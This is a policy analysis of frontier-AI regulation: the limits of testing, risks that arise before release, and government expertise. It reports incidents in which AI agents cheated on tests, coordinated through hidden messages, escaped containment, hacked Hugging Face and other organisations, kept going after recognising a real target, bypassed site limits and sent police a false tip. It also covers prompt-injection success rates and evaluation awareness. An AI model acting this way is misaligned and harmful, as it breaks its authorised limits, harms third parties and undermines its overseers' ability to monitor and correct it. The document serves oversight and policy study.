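Some failures are so rare that a test may never produce one. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

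(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, the clean test is still compatible with 3,000 failures a day.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at 10 million tasks |
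|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The table shows only how many failures a tester can rule out, and the true number may be zero in every row. To rule out more than one failure a day, a tester would need 30 million runs without a failure, which is as many tasks as customers would set in three days. Nobody could run close to that many tasks as long as the Zero Energy attack.

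The calculation helps in interpreting perfect scores. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but a result of 0% from 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of 3%, and even 0% from 10,000 runs would not show that the model never does this.

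How much this matters depends on the failure. Three thousand badly formatted spreadsheets a day would be a nuisance, but the same number of deleted databases would be a disaster. For the worst dangers, even one failure could be unacceptable.

Even the 3/n bound is optimistic, because it assumes the test runs are a random sample of real use. They are usually tasks that a test designer thought of, and customers will bring others. Repeating them does not make them more representative. If testers run 100 scenarios 100 times each, the bound for a failure that depends on the scenario is closer to 3% than to 0.03%, because the 10,000 runs cover only 100 scenarios. The calculation also assumes the graders catch every failure. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating first looked to peralice like grading errors, because the model had described its solutions inaccurately.

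OpenAI's simulation is closer to real use than most tests, but it has the same limit. Even if none of the 54,000 tasks had shown a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 1 in 18,000, which allows about 560 failures a day at 10 million tasks a day. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, who may not use the model as customers do.

Attacks are even less like a random sample, because attackers look for weak points and try again. In one set of tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in material such as web pages. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for persistence in a separate test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

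Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

### One version of a changing system

A test result belongs to the system that the testers used, including its settings, tools and safeguards. Developers change these often, sometimes within days.

For example, when Claude Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter, its score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Users complained that the model had become stupid. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, explains that only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5. The filter had sent the other nine to a different model because they seemed related to security, and the benchmark had scored each of those as zero. The model was as capable as before, but a customer using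 it for debugging had a very different product.

Outside testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the product with its refusals and substitutions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its main index, about 8% of tasks went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A regulator needs the first kind of measurement to judge what a thief could do with the unfiltered model, and the second to judge what customers could get from the product through ordinary misuse.

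New uses also appear after release. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and 26 days later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Tests of the first product would not have covered these agents. Because they work continuously, they have more chances to cause harm than a model that answers a question and stops.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that one-time certification of a model cannot work for systems that change between measurements. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. The three propose that a regulator instead certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state openly that early evaluations justify only provisional confidence.

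Continuous testing handles updates better than any single certificate could. It also produces evidence from real tasks, which a test before release cannot. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools. But monitoring may find a failure only after it has harmed someone, so it cannot replace a test for harms that must not happen even once. A regulator would also need to decide which changes are big enough to require a new test, since repeating the full test for every new prompt would be impractical.

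### Why a bad result is worth more than a good one

Defenders of testing can accept nearly all of these limits and still want tests, because most of the limits cast more doubt on a test that finds no danger than on one that finds some. If a model breaks into a realistic network during a test, better methods of drawing out its abilities will not remove the danger. The developer can add safeguards and the government can warn possible victims, even if no one has measured the model's full ability.

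Bad results have changed companies' risk assessments. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

The argument is more convincing for abilities than for behaviour. A model that cheats in an artificial scenario may not cheat in real use, and a faulty test can produce a false alarm, so testers need to check what caused a bad result. But investigating a false alarm usually does little harm compared with missing a real danger.

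Governments can reasonably use tests to trigger precautions, but they should be much more careful about using them to lift precautions. A model that can attack a hardened network needs strong safeguards, but failing to do so in a test doesn't show that a model can go without them, unless the testers have good evidence that they used close to its full ability.

### Which limits more access would ease

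Access would help most with elicitation. The ARC-AGI-3 scores rose when testers used settings the developer already understood, and a government tester could ask for the same help.

Deeper access to a model would only partly help testers deal with evaluation awareness. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, summarises a May 2026 event where about 40 experts from AI companies, testing organisations and policy institutions discussed the problem. The participants thought that testing a model through the connection ordinary customers use was no longer adequate, and that testers might need to see its raw reasoning and internal activity. They also warned that deeper access creates risks of theft and misuse. It would give testers more evidence but might not settle what that evidence means. Anthropic has full access to Mythos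 5.2, yet the effect of awareness is still unclear from the model's card.

More time with the finished model would do little to help a regulator find rare failures. Records of real use, by the developer's staff before release and by customers afterwards, would help more because they include situations that no test designer imagined. Prompt notice of changes would help the regulator keep its results up to date. Both require access to the company's records as well as to the model.

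Even full access would not fix saturation by itself, because someone still has to invent harder tests. Officials might use information about a model's size and training to anticipate a jump in its abilities, but they would still have to guess which abilities would improve. They also cannot learn before release what customers will later build with the model, because the customers do not yet know.

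## What risks arise before a model is released?

In January 2025, METR argued against relying on tests at release because three dangers arise earlier: theft, misuse by employees, and models acting on goals that nobody intended.

Theft is possible as soon as the model exists. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a thief with the company's algorithmic secrets can build a similar one. METR adds that this risk is hard to undo, because the weights can still be stolen after a company withdraws the model from customers or stops its own staff from using it.

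Employees might use a powerful model for ideological or practical ends without having to steal it. METR thinks the public would probably not want a few people deciding in secret how to use such a model. The model could also do harm without anyone directing it. METR imagines AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, sabotaging research, copying their weights to outside computers or recruiting human supporters through persuasion or coercion.

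Employees often work with a riskier version of a model than customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often remove safeguards for internal research and may let a model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Problems are also harder to notice from outside, because customers, researchers, journalists and competitors cannot see an internal model misbehave as they can a released one.

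METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strict security long before anyone uses them. It still wants developers to test models before release, because tests can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime or learning how to make weapons of mass destruction. But it complains that other precautions have received much less attention.

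When METR published this argument, it rested mostly on what might happen. Several incidents in 2026 now make it possible to check.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

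The trouble began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet use |
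| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation; it later rebuilds the shared system and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

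The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

The authorities first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Ten days after OpenAI's public statement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company asking for a briefing. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August.

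OpenAI attributes most of the damaging activity to an internal research model that it did not intend to release. A rule requiring a test before release would therefore not have applied to that model.

The incident fits METR's warning about unintended goals, though in a fairly mild form. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, as far as OpenAI could tell from their written reasoning. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going, with no gain in score, because they wrongly believed the grader would require more. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

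A regulator would have learned little about the danger inside the company by testing the finished product. OpenAI's later experiments showed that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A defender of testing at release could argue from this result that customers would have had a much safer product, and could also argue that the incident was a failure of containment.

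It is less clear that disclosure would have prevented the break-in. The people handling the July outage did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May, and a company cannot report a danger that its managers have not recognised. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but was not running them on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A duty to monitor internal tests might have helped more than a duty to report them.

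### Claude models in outside systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident dated from April.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

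The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's account gives no date for informing a public authority. In a letter to the company on 2 September, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that it had not answered when he asked whether it had disclosed such events to any government body. He added that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

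In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's systems in January, an incident the first review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

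Anthropic considers its July cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes the open connection, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target. Either way, outsiders suffered intrusions during internal tests, and neither they nor Anthropic noticed for weeks or months.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. In August, UK AISI, a government tester, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice until then. It had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety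 testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

These cases complicate the usual advice to test earlier and more often. Hacking tests are among the riskier uses of an unreleased model because testers usually switch off the safeguards. Each new testing body needs containment as good as the developer's, and developers' containment was inadequate in 2026.

### Unintended actions on real websites

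On 9 October, Anthropic reported a set of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around restrictions to reach data it had no permission to see. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic found the cases itself, briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

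One case shows how long notification can take. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it used a website to send Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised the delay. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

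This danger came from the company's own use of a model, which continues after release and can be quite different from customers' use. Few customers would have a model invent its own tasks on random websites. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale in July, so the danger did not strictly arise before release.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

The most consequential discovery by unreleased models became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards that do not have them by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

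Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. The case shows how voluntary disclosure can help, because the government could urge others to change their encryption before attackers learned of the weaknesses. It also supports testing before release, since the companies found the weaknesses while checking what their models could do.

The companies say they told the government "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates and their methods, so the public cannot judge how prompt they were. The companies also decided what to report. A government that depends on such decisions has no assurance that the next developer will decide the same way.

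The discovery makes the other two dangers METR describes more worrying. A thief or a dishonest employee with access to one of these models might have found the same weaknesses and told no one. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, presumably to guard against such people.

So far, though, there is much less evidence of theft or insider misuse than of models misbehaving. None of the 2026 incidents described above involved stolen weights or an employee deliberately using a model to do harm. In the closest case, a small group began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission, through a contractor's system, on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Anthropic had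 already begun to share that model, and someone who stole the weights could do far more than these users could.

### A right to information that comes too late

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for any regulator of internal models. A regulator normally has to establish that an activity falls under its rules before it can demand information, check whether the company is complying and act if it is not. For an internal model, establishing this requires facts that only the company has, such as how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how staff use it. But the regulator can demand those facts only after showing that the rules apply.

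Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would make developers of advanced AI give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights on request. But officials can't send a request to a developer if they don't know the law covers it. The bill's main penalty, a ban on deploying a model whose developer has not complied, applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law for years with a powerful internal system, and that officials might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

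The problem is less severe for famous companies. Officials already know that OpenAI develops frontier models, but they don't necessarily know which models it has internally. Before July 2026, an official with full power to demand OpenAI's records would have had no particular reason to ask about the research model that later broke into Hugging Face. New York's registration requirement for large developers has the same limit, because it identifies the companies but not their internal systems.

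Regulators in other industries avoid this problem by gathering information without waiting for a reason to ask for it. American nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their plans for clinical trials before starting them. The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to disclose information without being asked. Lawmakers would then have to decide when that duty begins.

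### Why release is an awkward starting point

Release is the obvious time for a regulator to check a model, because it is public and companies already test their models and publish system cards then. The regulator also has leverage at that point, because a company that wants to start selling a model has a strong reason to meet any legal requirements first.

That leverage can produce poor work. Companies are usually in a hurry to release, so they finish whatever stands in the way on time, whether or not they do it well. Safety researchers may spend weeks rushing to complete a document instead of studying the model.

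Tying duties to release also delays openness. While a company uses a model only internally, it does not have to explain the model to anyone, and it can postpone the explanation by postponing the release. If the duties are heavy, it might even keep its best model to itself, and the public would then know least about the most capable systems. A rule that begins at release also encourages people inside and outside the company to assume that everything before release is safe.

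### Other starting points

The duty could instead start when training uses more than a set amount of computing power. This would cover models that never go on sale, and it could apply early enough to require protection against theft. OpenAI describes the model behind the Hugging Face break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold that covered one would probably have covered the other.

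A model can become more dangerous without more training if its developer gives it new tools. Developers would also resist describing unannounced models for fear of helping competitors. If they had to finish the paperwork before training or internal use, they would simply rush to complete it earlier. Kwon and Casper suggest instead counting the computing power a company uses to run a model. A regulator could verify that figure more easily than a company's description of how it uses the model, but the figure might not track risk closely either.

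California and New York require large developers to send regulators a confidential summary each quarter of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Because the summary is due on a fixed schedule and no launch depends on it, developers have less reason to rush or skimp on the assessments. The summary can also cover unreleased models.

Periodic reports can miss changes that happen between them. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different system. The Hugging Face case moved at about that speed. The break-in came 60 days, less than a quarter, after the first message among OpenAI's agents. Reporting at intervals works if last quarter's model is a good guide to this quarter's and if the company's precautions have some margin. If AI development speeds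 up, companies would have to report more often.

Internal use is the trigger that best matches METR's concern, but it is hard to define. The California and New York laws refer to a developer using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the term. A model may gradually change from an experiment into a tool that staff rely on, with no clear start to its deployment. A broad definition would burden ordinary research, while a narrow one would let companies classify almost any use as research.

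Kwon and Casper propose basing the duty on what the model does, whatever the company calls it. The duty could apply when the company depends on the model's work, or when the model can reach sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger more closely, but the regulator would have to rely on the company to say whether a model met them. The first criterion might also have missed OpenAI's research model, which was still in training and testing when it caused harm. The other two would have been more likely to cover it.

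A duty could also begin with an event, such as a model demonstrating a dangerous new ability or escaping its test environment. The cryptographic discoveries would be an obvious example. An event trigger wastes little effort on harmless models, but a developer could train a model to score below the threshold, or treat each of a series of small changes as insignificant. A report after an incident may also come too late to help the victims.

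A regulator could combine these triggers. Companies would report every quarter on each model above a training threshold, so the regulator would know which systems exist, and they would immediately report any escapes or dangerous new abilities between those reports. Even then, the regulator would depend on the company noticing such events. Anthropic could not have promptly reported the intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6 in January, because it did not discover the intrusion until August.

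## How large is the gap in expertise between AI companies and governments?

Quarterly reports and incident notices help only if someone in government can understand them. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a specialist body that could interpret them, but these bodies are small compared with the companies they deal with.

### Money, staff and computing power

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the news site Transformer puts CAISI's funding for this year at about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding by that count, and it has more than three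 times the staff.

Building one frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so CAISI's regular annual budget would pay for at most a twentieth of one. The credits that Anthropic offered for Project Glasswing were worth up to $100 million, or ten years of that budget. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, mentions 17 assignments for the centre under President Trump's AI Action Plan, ranging from security research to the study of foreign competitors. An even split of the annual budget would give each one less than $600,000.

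The EU AI Office is larger, with over 140 employees, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But much of the office does other work, and the two units that matter most for frontier models, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, had 71 staff between them in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the office significantly under-resourced for its duties and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

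Regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, according to *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian research institute Mila. The UK's AI Security Institute pays well by government standards, but most of its offers still fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

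Computing power is less of an obstacle, at least for testing. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and many tests need very little computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at the Zero Energy range probably cost a few thousand dollars in total, at a median of $168 a run. Building the range was the expensive part, because it took specialists five months. A government would need far more computing power to repeat a company's training experiments, which is one reason it might ask for the results instead.

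### The condition of CAISI

Besides its funding problems, CAISI lacked stable leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

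Its public reports had not resumed either, according to the Associated Press, and in August members of Congress began asking why they had stopped. The administration apparently still allows reports on foreign models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) covered the order on 10 June, yet NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released six days later.

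Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, where they would answer to the president's science policy director and the National Cyber Director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

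Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June give the second view some support. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration took it offline, but according to Transformer its results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers were fighting over. If the centre's officials worked inside the White House, they might be heard sooner. But as long as the centre publishes nothing about American models, outsiders cannot check whether its findings have been altered or muted.

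Many people consider CAISI's staff some of the best technical specialists in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But their results are much less visible than Britain's. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is a rough measure, because companies decide what goes into their cards and CAISI may have reported findings that nobody published.

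### Four kinds of expertise

"Expertise" can mean at least four things in this debate, and the companies do not lead in all of them.

| Kind of expertise | What companies have | What governments have |
|---|---|---|
| General technical skill | Large teams of researchers and engineers | Small teams, some of them very good |
| Knowledge of a particular model | Months of use, early versions and internal test records | Usually a short period with a version the company supplies |
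| Knowledge of unpublished methods | Each company knows its own | Whatever companies show them or the law lets them demand |
| Knowledge of threats | Records of misuse on their own services | Intelligence, classified weapons research and long experience with spies |

A government can hire people with general technical skill, but knowledge of a particular model is harder to acquire, because it comes from working with that model and loses much of its value when the next one comes out. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a government job brings both, but their knowledge of OpenAI's models may be out of date within a year or so.

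Governments know least about AI companies' unpublished methods, but a government could eventually know more about them than any single company does, because companies keep their methods from each other. An official who had seen the methods of five companies might notice that one skips a precaution the other four take, which none of the five could discover alone.

Governments know more than AI companies about threats. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes work by CAISI and the US national laboratories that uses classified data to assess what information models contain about chemical and biological weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic could not do this properly by itself. A tester has to know which details are correct and which are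 still secret to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, and the people who know this cannot tell the company.

Governments also know more about espionage. CSET considers the leading American models vulnerable to theft by China and suggests that security agencies teach companies how to protect them. Agencies can't always explain how they learned of a threat, but they can pass on what they know about running secure facilities. Companies can help in return because they can see attackers using their products. Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to monitor this activity.

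Government testers can draw on expertise elsewhere in government only if they have access to it. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations but has to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on classified ones. Britain's arrangement looks simpler. UK AISI's cyber testers work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

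### Where a test depends on the developer

UK AISI's Zero Energy test shows how these kinds of knowledge combine. The institute needed nothing from OpenAI to design the range. Independence helped at this stage, because a developer that knew the network's layout could have trained a model to beat the test.

UK AISI depended on OpenAI to supply a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and to explain how that version related to the one customers would get. Testers may not be able to tell from a model's answers which version they have, and testing the wrong one can mislead them, as happened with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI also depends on developers, which reportedly give it versions with the guardrails disabled, according to Doolpa's *CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment AI Testing Deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026).

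Next came elicitation. The developer is usually the best source of advice on this, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at Zero Energy was harder to interpret than the newer models' success. Testers can study the records of its attempts, but OpenAI knows how the model behaved on hundreds of other tasks and could say whether the failure looked typical. The institute did not need OpenAI to explain the faulty router, which was part of the institute's own network.

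UK AISI relied on OpenAI more for some questions than for others. It could establish on its own that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it. It is harder to judge whether the released product is dangerous, because that depends on filters, account checks and monitoring. Outsiders can attack the filters and count how often they fail, but only OpenAI can see how the filters perform against real customers or how quickly its staff respond to an alert.

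Officials need little help to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they need the developer to interpret a model's failure on a test or to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Those last two findings are the ones a company most wants when it is about to release a model.

### Can a regulator read what it receives?

Officials who need help interpreting a test could be completely unable to interpret a company's training records and internal documents. Von Knebel uses the term "information capture" for cases where a company overwhelms a regulator with complex material or sends only the evidence that suits it. A regulator that cannot assess the material ends up relying on the company's explanation of it. Christoph sees a related risk in Europe, where the new rules could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety.

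The volume of transcripts alone is daunting. The 71 people in the AI Office's two main units would need about 64 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins, if each person read one a minute, eight hours a day, 220 days a year.

A regulator doesn't need to read everything, and some of the most useful facts are easy to understand. An inspector with no training in machine learning could have asked why OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

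Other documents require a specialist. An official would need to know how training rewards work, and probably how OpenAI uses them, to find in the training records that the company had sometimes rewarded shortcuts.

Sometimes the company cannot interpret its own evidence either. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 leaves the effect of evaluation awareness unclear. In such cases, the gap in expertise is smaller than it looks because nobody has the answer. Disclosure would still show officials that the company was unsure, which a short, confident summary might hide.

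The objection is strongest when companies disclose selectively. Even an excellent specialist cannot assess documents that a company withholds. A regulator can look for gaps by comparing companies, asking follow-up questions and running its own tests, but all of these take skilled staff. The objection is therefore a good argument against demanding a large amount of material before anyone can use it, but a weaker one against demanding a few plain facts now.

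### Hiring and outside help

Britain has gone furthest in building its own expertise. In 2023 the testing organisation Apollo Research wrote in *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* that governments often lack the skill to write technical standards and rely heavily on outsiders. It considered the British taskforce, which became UK AISI, a rare exception. The institute's leaders now include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

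The AI Security Institute recruits experts partly by supplementing civil service pay. At the highest grade in its advertisement, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. The institute also offers benefits that a company may not, including early access to several developers' models and research time without product deadlines. However, security rules limit who can apply, since candidates need clearance and should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years.

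The EU has found recruitment harder. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in two early rounds and attracted researchers from Google and UK AISI, but for a time it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

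The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and appoint some of them to evaluate a model. Von Knebel notes that expert panels are cheap and quick to set up, but officials can ignore their advice, and industry can end up with too many seats. Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, so a panel may compete with the regulator for the same specialists. Experts who come for one case also take much of what they learned with them when they leave. Von Knebel warns that outside expertise can leave a regulator more dependent unless its own staff learn from it.

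CAISI advertises federal jobs, places for guest researchers and partnerships with nonprofits, and it has an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. Congress may give it more money. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed one amendment to authorise $100 million and another to remove the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire, but withdrew both because the right numbers were still unclear.

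Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better. Establishing the centre in law may matter more than the money, because it would make the centre harder for an administration to sideline. A specialist who could earn far more at a company has little reason to join an office whose director can be gone in four days.

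AI tools could help with reading the records. Anthropic's July review of its test runs found break-ins within a day, which would be impossible for people reading each record, but it missed the earlier intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator using similar tools would have to expect such misses and would need staff who know what to search for and can check the results.

A government would also have to choose a model to read the company's documents. The most capable models belong to the companies under examination, and no developer would want its trade secrets passing through a competitor's service. A government could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, though that model would be less capable. This would protect the documents, but no model could find records that a company never kept or never handed over.

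## What would a regulator need to see besides the finished model?

A regulator with a few dozen specialists cannot read everything a company holds, so it has to work out which records it needs to answer its questions. It could answer some questions with deeper access to the model. For others, it would need to know what went into the model, what the company already knows about it and what staff do with it.

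### How deep access can go

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. The intermediate results are called "activations". The model then gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule picks one token, and the process repeats.

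The usual labels for access describe how much of this process a tester can see or change. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning; try early versions or one without safeguards; switch safety filters on and off |
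| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, change the sampling rule, see the filters' verdicts and train the model further on chosen data |
| White-box | Also see and change all activations; see gradients, which show how the result would shift if an internal number changed; set the goal of further training; examine the filters directly |

These labels can mislead. A tester with early versions, raw reasoning and no filters may learn far more than one with only the public product, although both have black-box access. Researchers also define the labels differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) counts some analysis of gradients as grey-box, while the 2026 taxonomy, which Tlaie co-wrote, puts gradients under white-box. A law that required "grey-box access" would have to list what that access includes.

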